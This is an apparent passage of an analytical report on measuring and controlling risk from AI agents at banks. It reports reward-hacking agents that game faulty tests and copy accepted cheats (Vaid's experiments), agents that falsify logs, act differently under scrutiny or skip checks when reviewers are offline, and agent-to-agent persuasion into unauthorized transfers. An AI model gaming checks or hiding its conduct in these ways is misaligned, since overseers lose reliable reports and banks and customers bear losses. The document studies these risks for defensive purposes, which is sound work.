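OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security flaws, does include misalignment among the risks of AI agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) list ten risks, most of which involve an attacker or a security weakness. In "Agent Goal Hijack", for instance, outsiders redirect an agent with hidden text. "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" covers polished explanations that persuade a person to approve a harmful action, which should concern any bank that relies on reviewers. The last entry is "Rogue Agents",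 which they describe as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of that entry, lists reward hacking and agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives. An attack may be the initial cause, but an agent counts as rogue because of how it behaves afterwards. This definition is practical because a bank can observe behaviour more easily than its origin, but it groups together two quite different problems. If a fraudster's document corrupted the agent's stored memory, the bank can wipe the memory. If the agent learned the behaviour in training, every copy of the model may have it, including copies at other firms.

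OWASP's list includes misaligned goals, but the Basel types, the 2019 ORX taxonomy and the FINOS catalogue do not. OWASP writes for people who build and defend software, so the person at a bank who files operational losses may never have opened its list.

### Should AI have a category of its own?

There are good reasons for the OCC's view that AI changes existing risks rather than forming a category of its own. The fraud team's knowledge of how to trace a payment still applies when an agent sent it. A separate category could also lead to double counting, since an agent's $80,000 transfer to a fraudster would be both a fraud loss and an AI loss. And as agents take over more of a bank's work, an AI category could grow to include nearly every loss, as a category for "losses involving computers" would today.

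The argument against the OCC's view is that a cause shared by many losses may not be visible in any one category. After an update, a model might refund too freely, skip identity checks and misstate fees. Payment operations would see the refunds, the fraud team would see a few impostors, and compliance would see the misstated fees. Each team could sensibly fix its own problem without learning that the update caused all three.

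An enormous theft in October 2026 offers a test, because the thieves made use of the victim's own AI. Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the impact on the company, a cryptocurrency exchange, at about $6.3 billion. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the steps that Binance later described:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a doctored developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and some colleagues did.
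2. In September, a fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who downloaded a coding "assignment" onto a work computer during an interview. It contained malicious code.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised two more machines. One belonged to the wallet engineer from June and held a token that allowed its holder to deploy software.
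4. On 29 October, they used the stolen credentials to run a malicious program inside Binance's systems. Several of the company's wallets then sent out their contents in about four minutes.

This theft is clearly external fraud under the Basel scheme, and the OCC's approach works well here. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that every step apart from the AI tool was a classic technique and that "None of it required a model". Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) likewise notes that Binance's preliminary account does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. Filing $6.3 billion under "AI" would have drawn attention away from the work computer, the token and the wallet system, where much of the fix was needed.

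But the label "external fraud" omits what was new about the attack. Segal argued that people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but have seldom asked what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. A bank that learned only that Binance had been hacked would have no particular reason to check which machines its internal AI tools can reach.

Some evidence also points to a wider cause. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive said the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push and would tighten them again. The article does not link those permissions to the theft, so it does not show that the AI push caused it. Still, loosening permissions across a company could lead to fraud in one department and a data leak in another, and a list of event types would not show that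 they share a cause.

The June intrusion is another warning about near misses. Binance apparently lost little more than a computer and had to change some passwords, so the intrusion would have been a minor entry in any loss database, but the attackers learned whom to target. Segal also notes that an employee tricked in a job interview has a personal reason to keep quiet, though he has no evidence that this happened at Binance. A manager who has just persuaded the board to give an agent more permissions has a similar reason not to report it when the agent skips a check and no harm results.

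Intruders used Binance's AI tool, and nobody has suggested that the tool had aims of its own. The case is therefore evidence about how to classify a loss that involves AI, not about how often agents are misaligned. The classification would depend heavily on who or what initiated the loss. If an internal agent had drained the wallets without any outsider's help, the loss would have been the same $6.3 billion, but it would have counted as neither internal nor external fraud, because no internal party or third party would have been involved.

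A bank can act on both the OCC's argument about who should own a loss and its critics' argument about what the bank should be able to see, since each is the stronger argument on its question. The Basel Committee's guidelines already allow a taxonomy to sort exposures by cause as well as by event type, and to flag those that are partly model or technology risk. The $80,000 loss can stay with payment operations and also carry a tag for the agent involved. The OCC does not ask banks to add up losses by such a tag, but nothing in its framework prevents it. For the twelve bad transfers, a query on the tag would return the total of $960,000, however staff had filed them.

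The tag should record facts the bank can establish, such as the model version, the documents the agent had read, the permission it used, and whether its log matched an independent record. Near misses need the same tag, even if the bank lost nothing. The cause will often be uncertain, so the form should allow "undetermined" and name someone in the second line to revisit those entries. If the only choices are human error, system failure and fraud, staff will pick one, and the next reader will assume someone worked out the cause.

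## Can agent harm be measured like credit loss?

A bank can split an agent's expected harm into three factors, much as it does the expected loss on a loan, which helps it see which permissions are dangerous. A board should not yet trust the resulting loss figure, because nobody has a long enough record of agent losses to estimate the factors. The most developed version of the method also assumes that the worst harm starts with an outside attacker, so it leaves out an agent that pursues a goal of its own.

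That version is in the first chapter of Nagaraj and Lee's work on financial stability. They use it to argue that only prevention can keep irreversible harm within a bank's limits.

### From a bad loan to a bad transfer

A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank would then lose, times the amount owed at that point. Suppose a borrower who owes $200,000 has a 3% chance of defaulting, and the bank would recover 60% of the debt from the collateral. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.40 × $200,000, or $2,400. The bank covers this sum through the interest it charges.

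For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee write:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity is the size of the harm times the share that the bank can't recover. To recover anything, the bank has to notice the harm in time and be able to undo it. If staff notice 90% of wrong credits in time and can reverse 95% of those, the bank recovers about 85% of the money and loses 15%. It recovers nothing from an irrevocable transfer to another bank.

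Blast radius is how many accounts, records, systems or dollars the agent's action can reach. Borrowers in trouble tend to draw on unused credit lines, so a lender's exposure can grow as default becomes more likely. Nagaraj and Lee expect unused permissions to increase exposure in a similar way. If an agent's login works on the payroll system, payroll is within its blast radius even if the agent has never opened it, and an attacker may be the first to use that access.

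A bank can estimate blast radius from its access records and test how quickly staff reverse a wrong credit. The probability of a harmful action is much harder to estimate, and it is the factor that depends most on what the agent is trying to do.

### Twelve chances to do harm

Nagaraj and Lee derive that probability from the risk at each step. If *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step, the agent gets through one step safely with probability 1 − *h*, and through *T* steps with probability (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The chance of at least one harmful action in the session is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

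The paper's simulated session has 12 steps. Its figure for *h*, the chance of financial harm at each step, is 0.004 in an ordinary session, which gives about a 4.7% chance of at least one harmful action. Under attack, *h* rises to 0.18 and that chance rises to about 91%.

When *h* is small, doubling the number of steps raises this probability slightly less than proportionally, not more than proportionally as they write. With *h* at 0.004, the probability is 4.7% for 12 steps and 9.2% for 24, a little under double, because a session with two harmful actions counts only once. The expected *number* of harmful actions does double. Their broader point, that a bank takes on more risk the longer an agent runs before anyone checks it, doesn't depend on this error.

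More seriously, the formula treats the steps as independent. That is reasonable for slips such as misread account numbers, but less so for misalignment. An agent that misbehaves at every step of one session in 250, and never otherwise, also has a rate per step of 0.004. But it does harm in only 0.4% of sessions, rather than the 4.7% the formula gives, and each of those sessions contains twelve harmful actions. A bank that measured only the rate per step would overestimate the number of incidents and underestimate their severity.

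### When everything goes wrong at once

Defaults cluster in recessions, so credit analysts model them with a common factor that affects many borrowers together. Nagaraj and Lee also give the agent a common factor, an attack, which makes every part of the formula worse at the same time. They simulated 500,000 sessions without added controls, and about 3% of them came under attack.

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
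|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful financial action at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the harm the bank can recover | 85% | 25% |
| Blast radius, relative to normal | 1 | 2.5 |

On these numbers alone, expected harm is about 240 times as high in a session under attack. The simulation also includes irreversible transfers, which are more likely under attack as well.

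Multiplying the factors' averages across all sessions gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The actual average in the simulation is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much, because bad values of the factors tend to occur in the same sessions. A bank could easily make this mistake if separate teams estimated the factors. The security team might estimate how often the agent does harm, operations how much the bank recovers, and the technology department how far the damage spreads. Even if each estimate were right on average, their product would be too low.

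The gap is much wider for the worst sessions. One session in a thousand loses at least $373,084, which is 210 times the average. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions, although they affect only 3% of sessions overall.

None of these figures is a forecast. At a million sessions a year, an average loss of $1,775 per session would total almost $1.8 billion, and no bank would run a customer-service agent at that loss. The ratio of 2.1 also depends on the parameters Nagaraj and Lee chose, since the two averages would be equal if an attack changed only one of the factors.

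### What value-at-risk leaves out

Risk managers often summarise bad outcomes with value-at-risk, the loss that a chosen share of cases do not exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. The same agent can look much safer on one measure than on the other.

Suppose that six of an agent's 1,000 sessions lose $80,000 each and the rest lose nothing. The 99% value-at-risk is zero, because more than 99% of sessions lose nothing. The 99% expected shortfall is $48,000, the average loss across the ten worst sessions. A risk committee that saw only the value-at-risk would think the agent was harmless.

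Something similar happens in the simulation. Without added controls, the 99% value-at-risk is about $17,000 and the 99% expected shortfall is about $166,000. As Nagaraj and Lee add review and reversibility together, the value-at-risk drops below the bank's $2,500 limit, but the expected shortfall levels off above it. Their parameters imply about three irreversible transfers per thousand sessions before any review, which is rare enough for all of them to fall beyond the 99% cut-off.

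The value-at-risk of two risks combined can also be greater than the sum of their separate values-at-risk. Suppose a bank runs two independent services, each with a 0.6% chance of losing $80,000 in a session. Each has a 99% value-at-risk of zero. If we take one session from each, the chance that at least one loses the money is about 1.2%, so the pair has a 99% value-at-risk of $80,000. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the expected shortfall of a combination is never more than the sum of the expected shortfalls of its parts.

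Expected shortfall is the better measure for an agent that can send money, but it is harder to estimate because it averages over the cases a bank has seen least often. The simulation has 5,000 sessions in its worst 1%, whereas a real bank might have a handful of serious incidents, or none. A per-session limit can also seem stricter than it is. If the worst 1% of a million sessions lose $2,500 each on average, the bank loses $25 million on those sessions while staying within its limit.

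### Is there an equivalent of capital?

Banks hold capital, money from their owners that absorbs losses larger than expected. International rules for loans size it against a loss so high that it should occur about once in a thousand years. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have nothing equivalent, for three reasons:

- **No common unit.** Capital is in dollars, but exposed customer records and compliance breaches are not.
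- **No interchangeable buffer.** A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, but a bank can't use spare reviewers to reverse a payment. Controls also have diminishing returns. In the simulation, the first units of review capacity each lower the 99% value-at-risk by about $4,056, and the last by about $589.
- **Irreversibility.** A reserve does not undo a leak of customer data.

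The argument from irreversibility is convincing for leaked data but not for money. If the agent sends $80,000 to a stranger, the bank reimburses the customer, records the loss and carries on with $80,000 less capital. It does the same when a borrower disappears with a loan that is never recovered. Nagaraj and Lee say that capital works because a later inflow can make up for a monetary loss, yet they list an irrevocable payment among the harms capital cannot cover. Banks already hold operational risk capital for losses such as fraud and misdirected payments.

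A better reason not to rely on capital for these transfers is that they could be too frequent. Capital is meant for unusually bad years. The simulated bank would have 660 irrecoverable transfers in a normal year, so it would have to treat their cost as a running expense.

Nagaraj and Lee would have the bank calculate the cheapest set of controls that keeps each kind of harm within its limit, rather than an amount of capital. In a simplified version of their model, a control for one kind of recoverable harm needs a strength of ln(*H*/*B*)/*λ*, where *H* is the expected shortfall without the control, *B* is the limit and *λ* is how effective each unit of the control is. Because of the logarithm, halving a limit requires the same extra strength however strict the limit already is. In their worked example, the whole set of controls costs 8.88 in arbitrary units, and halving the limit on data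 exposure would add about 0.8. A board debating its risk appetite could use such a figure to see what a stricter limit would cost before voting for one.

### Does only prevention work?

The chapter's central theorem is that no amount of review or reversibility can keep irreversible harm within a sufficiently tight limit, so the bank needs prevention. The argument is short enough to follow with their numbers:

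1. Each irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000. In the worst attack scenario they allow for, such transfers occur in about 0.59% of sessions.
2. About 59% of the worst 1% of sessions could therefore contain one, which puts the average loss in that group at no less than about $29,700.
3. Review and reversibility change neither the size nor the frequency of these transfers.
4. The limit is $2,500, so no combination of review and reversibility can meet it.

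The simulated expected shortfall from these transfers is higher still, at $147,979, because most of them are well above the $50,000 minimum. The calculation is useful at the design stage because a bank needs only a rough frequency and a minimum size to run it.

The argument depends entirely on step 3, Nagaraj and Lee's assumption (A3) that review cannot stop an irreversible action. In their own simulation, however, maximum review reduces irreversible transfers from about 3 per thousand sessions to 0.66, a cut of nearly four-fifths. The theorem therefore describes a bank where the money has gone before a reviewer can act, unlike the simulated bank.

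Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this limitation. If review blocks an irreversible action with probability *q*, the minimum in step 2 is multiplied by 1 − *q*, and review can partly replace prevention. They call the theorem a claim about how a particular system is built, and say the system's designers must defend that claim case by case.

These transfers are rare enough that their expected shortfall drops in proportion to the share that reviewers block. Reviewers would have to block 98.3% of the transfers to reduce it from $147,979 to $2,500, but the simulated reviewers block nearly 80%.

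Prevention is also a percentage in this model, and the cheapest acceptable design sets it at 99.1%. A reviewer who reliably stopped 99.1% of bad transfers would meet the financial limit as well as software that did the same. The harm would still be possible. If the figure means that 99.1% of attempts fail, about 50 would still succeed in a million sessions at the worst-case rate.

So the theorem supports prevention as a category less than its wording suggests, but there is a good practical argument for prevention in this case. Two reviewers who each catch 90% of bad transfers would together catch 99% if both see every transfer and their mistakes are unrelated. If both read a summary that the agent wrote, their mistakes are strongly related. A permission system doesn't use the summary, so a persuasive agent has no advantage over it. Holding outgoing payments for an hour also helps, because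 it takes them out of the irreversible class.

### What is "attacker cost" when nobody is attacking?

A bank can't prepare for every imaginable attack, so Nagaraj and Lee give each scenario a score that rises with the effort and skill it requires and the attacker's risk of being caught. The bank sets a ceiling on that score and prepares for the most damaging attack below it.

This makes sense for fraudsters, who prefer cheap attacks to spectacular ones. In one exercise, Nagaraj and Lee fixed the controls at a level that was acceptable under normal conditions, then worsened conditions one factor at a time. Doubling the frequency of attacks broke some of the bank's limits but not others. Worsening all the factors moderately at once broke every limit, by 1.5 to 2.3 times. A red team that looked only for one dramatic flaw would miss this kind of combined attack, which is the one most worth preparing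 for.

Effort, skill and the risk of being caught can deter a fraudster, but it is much less clear what would deter an agent that was itself the source of harm. The agent needs no effort to get in, because the bank gave it a login. It needs no skill beyond what the bank already pays for, and that skill grows with each model update. Only the risk of being caught still applies, and only to an agent that behaves better when it expects scrutiny. A bank can estimate how much effort, skill and risk a fraud involves by hiring people to attempt it, but it has no comparable way to find out what would deter its agent.

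The motive also differs, since Nagaraj and Lee's attacker tries to do as much harm as possible for the cost, while the agent with the refund habit isn't trying to harm the bank. The habit does less harm per session than an attack but occurs far more often. Undeserved refunds of $800,000 a year come to an expected loss of 80 cents per session. The three-factor formula is easy to apply to this habit once somebody has noticed it, but a list of attack scenarios would probably never include it.

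A cautious bank could assume that the agent will do the worst its permissions allow. The estimated harm then depends on the blast radius and on controls the agent can't influence, and evidence of good behaviour makes no difference. This assumption is sensible when deciding whether the agent should be able to send $80,000 to another bank. It is too strict for small, reversible refunds, where the rate of misbehaviour measured in live use is good enough.

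One part of Nagaraj and Lee's attack model does apply to misalignment. Their attacker suppresses logs, which makes recovery harder in the sessions where more is going wrong. An agent that falsifies its own log has the same effect, so a bank that estimated its recovery rate from honest mistakes would overestimate the rate for concealed ones. Nagaraj and Lee do not model an agent that hides its behaviour, but they say the ability to recognise and game an evaluation should count as a separate adversarial channel.

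### Can insurers supply the numbers?

Insurers have a commercial reason to estimate the same factors. The pricing formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses together. The paper would measure exposure by how much a firm uses AI, much as a motor insurer might track miles driven. Trout works for AIUC, which insures AI agents.

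Severity is the easiest of these to estimate, because a data breach or bad financial advice costs about as much whether a person or an agent caused it. But as far as Trout and colleagues know, public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs. They suggest estimating probability from tests of the particular system until claims data accumulate. A premium based on those tests will be too low if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

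AIUC also looked at whether incidents are becoming rarer relative to use. It combined public incident reports, lawsuits and AI companies' disclosures into one index, and user numbers, computing volume and business spending into another. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index nearly quadrupled, but the usage index grew about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any single data source gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

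That is mildly encouraging, but a bank couldn't use it as a loss rate. Trout and colleagues point out that the series has only three annual data points, mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked, and mostly reflects consumer use. Firms also have good reason not to disclose internal failures. Most importantly, a falling number of incidents doesn't measure their size, and Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing. Their examples range from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026.

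Past losses may also be a poor guide to a technology that changes this fast. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. Claims from two years ago would involve agents that could do only a small fraction of what today's can. Many insurers have responded by excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests they don't trust the available numbers either.

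In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) price each task separately, using a log of the agent's actions and what the customer stands to lose. They score every action on five features, including its blast radius and whether anyone can undo it. They multiply the rest by the irreversibility score, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The premium is the expected loss plus a charge based on expected shortfall.

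In a simulated set of 25,000 tasks, this reduced the average pricing error to $569, from about $17,700 when everyone using the same product was charged the same price. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial deployments by up to $55,000. The bank's agent would be among those undercharged, since it combines an ordinary model with access to payments.

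No completed claims histories for AI agents exist yet, so Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" losses from their own rules and severity scenarios. The small error of $569 therefore shows that their method can reproduce those assumptions, not that it can predict what a bank will lose. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, their risk score was only modestly good at picking out failures. It was higher for a failed run than for a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that the warning signs differ by job. Heavy activity often signals trouble in coding, whereas a customer-service agent may fail by doing too little, so a bank would have to recalibrate the score with its own data.

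Xu and colleagues stress that pricing a loss correctly doesn't prevent it. On 1,000 of the coding runs, using the same signals to decide when to step in reduced the 95% expected shortfall by 72%. This use of the signals is more promising for a bank, because the bank only has to rank actions by risk, not predict what each will cost.

### A warning from operational risk

Banks have tried to model rare, severe losses. Under the advanced measurement approach, large banks used their own models to set the capital they held against operational risk. A common technique was to estimate how often losses occurred and how large they were, then combine these into a distribution of total annual losses. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the same technique for agents, because their harmful actions are rare and severe and have no stable base rate.

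The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the advanced approach because supervisors had found the models too complex and banks' methods too varied for anyone to compare the results. The variation affected banks' published capital ratios and eroded confidence in them. A trade article from the time, *Basel op risk modelling blow shifts focus to Pillar 2*, adds that the figures swung widely from quarter to quarter even within one bank, and attributes this to the treatment of correlation, other firms' losses and hypothetical scenarios. A model of agent harm would depend on all three, with far less data.

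The replacement is a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. Among its early critics, Peters (2016) and two co-authors argued that it was unstable and insensitive to risk, and wanted to keep internal models but standardise them. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, found that it did not respond properly when a bank's risks changed. For example, on the day a bank lets its customer-service agent send money to other banks, neither its financial statements nor its past losses change, so its required capital stays the same.

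American regulators are now following the Basel Committee. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), they proposed in March to remove internal models for operational and credit risk from the largest banks' capital rules. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board is due to vote on final rules on 10 December 2026. So regulators are coming to trust banks' own estimates less, even for loans, where defaults are plentiful and the three-factor formula works best.

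But another trade article, *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, reported that banks would still use the models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules under which a bank assesses its own risks and supervisors review the result. Supervisors had objected to using the models to set a minimum capital requirement that had to be comparable across banks, but a bank can still use a rough model to choose between its own options.

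The three-factor formula is best used to compare agent designs, which the bank can often do without knowing *h*. Lowering the agent's maximum transfer from $80,000 to $8,000 cuts the most the bank can lose in one transfer by 90%, whatever the agent is trying to do. The bank should also cap the daily total, because otherwise the agent could make ten transfers instead of one.

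## What does a firm-by-firm view miss when many agents share one model?

A risk officer who assesses agents one at a time will miss losses from many agents failing together. A bank may run hundreds of copies of its customer-service agent, and other banks may rent the same model, so all these agents share any fault in the model. Agents also read one another's work, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team.

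### Why pooling stops working

Lenders depend on diversification. If borrowers default independently, good luck with some tends to offset bad luck with others, and the average loss per loan becomes more predictable as the number of loans grows. For *K* independent risks of equal size, the uncertainty in the average is proportional to 1/√*K*, so with 256 risks the uncertainty is one sixteenth of what it would be with a single risk.

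Nagaraj and Lee simulated the buffer a bank would need per agent to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. The buffer is $2,245 for a single agent. With 256 independent agents, it drops to $153 each, much closer to the expected loss of $59. If the 256 agents share one base model, it is $782 each, which raises the total from about $39,000 to about $200,000. The parameters are illustrative, and the fivefold difference depends on how closely they chose to link the agents' bad sessions.

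They also write that agents on a shared model earn no credit for diversification. This overstates their result, since $782 is only about a third of $2,245. Pooling still removes the errors peculiar to each agent, but not the errors that all of them make at once.

A small example from their second chapter shows why. Each agent loses an average of 0.15 units to ordinary errors. In 3% of periods, a bad model update adds one unit to every agent's loss, so the expected loss per agent is 0.18. The worst 5% of periods include all of the bad updates, so the shared loss in those periods averages 3/5, or 0.6, and the total loss per agent averages 0.75. These figures don't depend on the number of agents, as long as there are enough for their separate errors to average out.

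A tendency learned in training can act like the bad update. If the agent skips identity checks only when the reviewers are offline, the bank may see no problem for months, and then find every copy skipping checks on the same night. A clean record across 256 copies is much weaker evidence against such a tendency than clean records from 256 independent agents would be.

### How trouble passes between agents

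An attacker who takes over one agent can compromise others through a shared password or tool. Nagaraj and Lee model this as an epidemic. If each agent connects to *c* others on average, and a compromise crosses each connection with probability *q*, one compromised agent infects about *cq* more. With four connections and a 20% chance of crossing each, *cq* is 0.8, and an outbreak dies out after reaching about five agents on average. Once *cq* is above one, a large outbreak becomes possible, and the share *S* of agents it reaches satisfies *S* = 1 − e<sup>−*cqS*</sup>. At *cq* = 2, *S* is about 80%.

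Dividing the agents into 16 groups with no shared credentials would limit the same outbreak to about 5% of them, provided it starts in one place. An attacker who gets into every group would remove this benefit. The calculation is also for many agents connected at random, whereas a real bank's agents probably connect through a few busy systems.

Agents can also spread a compromise by persuasion. A compromised agent might tell the payments agent that a manager has approved a transfer, and the payments agent would then send it with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add the strength of this route to that of the technical route. If the technical route has a strength of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, which is above the threshold of one, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of agents. A security team that measured only credentials and tools would find 0.8 and see no cause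 for concern. Adding the two strengths assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the problem by both routes. If it can only persuade others, a large outbreak requires one of the routes to exceed one on its own.

Deference between agents can increase harm even without an attacker. Suppose each agent's harmful behaviour rises by a fraction *λ* of its peers' average. Total harm is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *λ*), so a *λ* of 0.5 doubles it. More surprisingly, if agents defer more when conditions are bad, harm can be concentrated in a few periods even when the agents have no fault in common. Nagaraj and Lee gave every agent a different model, with no shared fault, and set *λ* at 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. Average harm was 0.294 in the worst 5% of periods, compared with 0.173 overall, and adding agents would not close the gap.

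On this account, using different models doesn't guarantee independence. But the result depends on deference rising under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own information in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for people. That suggests deference is low in ordinary conditions, but the experiment didn't test stressful ones.

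Adding monitors helps less when their errors are correlated, and the same is true of adding agents or repeating one test scenario. Five monitors that all read the agent's own log do little better than one. If monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors removes 40% of the error variance, compared with 80% if their errors were independent. At that correlation, no number of monitors can remove more than half.

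Some failures don't change anything the monitors measure. If every monitor counts transfers and none checks the recipients, an agent can send the usual number of transfers to the wrong people undetected. Nagaraj and Lee derive these limits for an idealised system with well-behaved random noise, but the practical advice doesn't depend on those assumptions. The bank should draw its monitors' data from different sources, such as the payment system and customer complaints. It should also record attempted transfers, because blocked ones don't appear in account balances.

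### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Nagaraj and Lee's agents exist only as equations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether real agents pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents used six commercial models, though the first 14 experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

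Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass it. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had usually marked as accepted or rejected.

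Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The table gives the main comparisons from the team and network experiments.

| Situation | Cheated | Compared with | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | A new problem, after an empty record | 32% |
| Network of 256, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% | Network of 256, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
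| Network of 256, honest agents silent | 30% | Network of 256, honest agents post warnings | 12% |

When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, they copied it far more often if it was labeled as accepted in the record. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

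Rejecting cheats gave much less protection than a risk officer would hope. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

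The network figures of 44% and 2% are weaker evidence of copying than the label experiments, because something else, such as an easily gamed problem, could lead both an agent and its neighbour to cheat. The comparison between warnings and silence is better evidence because Vaid controlled which networks received warnings.

Some results were reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, where nothing was labeled "accepted", all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. But every task was programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so none of the percentages is an estimate for a bank.

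The mechanism could easily arise in a bank, however. Customer-service agents may read one another's case notes, and the refund software may mark a refund "approved" just because it is under the limit. If one agent refunds a customer without checking the ledger, the next agent sees that shortcut marked as approved. A validator who runs 3,000 sessions with a single agent and finds no misbehavior has bounded only how often the agent misbehaves alone. To learn how it behaves alongside other agents, the validator could give it a copy of the live case notes, plant an approved shortcut among them, and count how often the agent takes it.

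Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the bank, that would mean comparing the refund with the ledger before any other agent can read the note. Removing rejected work from the shared record seems sensible too, although Vaid hasn't tested it.

### Two hundred lenders that all pass the check

A group of agents can also do harm when none of them breaks a rule. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from Santander's AI lab, simulates 200 automated components that approve or refuse credit using simple decision rules, not language models.

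The applicants came from two equally creditworthy groups. One group had sparse credit records, so the components' estimates for it were noisier (0.65 compared with 0.30). Each component lowered an applicant's score by that noise multiplied by the component's caution level, so doubling the caution doubled the difference between the groups' penalties. At a caution level of 0.3, applicants with sparse records lost 0.195 points and the others lost 0.09.

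Every component always passed its control, which checked that two applicants with the same adjusted score got the same decision. But all the components also responded to one shared signal about losses on the bank's loans, and they grew more cautious together. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates between the groups rose from 5 to 41 percentage points, averaged across 20 runs.

This is good evidence that the check was poor, but weaker evidence about groups of agents. A single component with the same rule would also refuse more applicants with sparse records, and an ordinary comparison of its approval rates would reveal this. Having 200 components matters because they share a signal. They all became stricter at the same time, so an applicant refused by one has little chance with another. The paper acknowledges that its example is mainly about shared signals and unequal measurement.

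The proposed remedy, called ARIA, adds controls on the group to those on each agent. It has six parts:

- written policies, with an owner for each
- monitoring of outcomes across all the agents
- limits on each agent's authority
- a way to reduce that authority while the agents are running
- a procedure for changing the policies after incidents
- regular practice for human reviewers, so that they stay able to judge the agents' work

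In the simulation, software monitored the difference in approval rates. When it exceeded 5 points, the software reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and corrected the rest in proportion to the excess. The difference ended at 5.2 points. That success depended heavily on ideal conditions, since the software always had the true difference and acted at once. A real lender would have late and incomplete data on its applicants. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues leave those problems, and the cost to the business, to field trials.

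### What one risk officer can do

The bank first needs to find out which agents depend on which. Narayanan and Nagaraj would record this in the bank's inventory, so that when one agent fails validation, software suspends every agent that relies on its output. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. The method works only for declared links, and people could easily forget to declare that one agent reads another's case notes.

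Restricting agents' permissions can also reduce the harm from a shared fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the shared part of irreversible harm is proportional to the fraction of agents exposed to the fault. If only a quarter of the copies can send money to other banks, that part falls by three quarters, as long as the other copies can't persuade those agents to send it for them. Introducing a new model version gradually limits exposure in the same way. If 5% of sessions use it for the first two weeks, a bad update reaches 5% of customers during that time.

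Limits need to apply to the whole group of copies as well as to each one. Two hundred copies with a daily cap of $100,000 each can send $20 million a day. A shared daily cap of $2 million, enforced in the payment software, holds whether the copies fail separately or together, although some customers will have to wait on a busy day.

Using several suppliers is the most obvious protection against a shared fault, and the hardest to judge. If each of two models has an independent 3% chance of a bad update in a given period, a bank dividing its agents evenly between them has a 5.9% chance of at least one bad update. Nearly all of those incidents would affect only half the bank's agents, and the chance of both models having a bad update in the same period is about one in a thousand.

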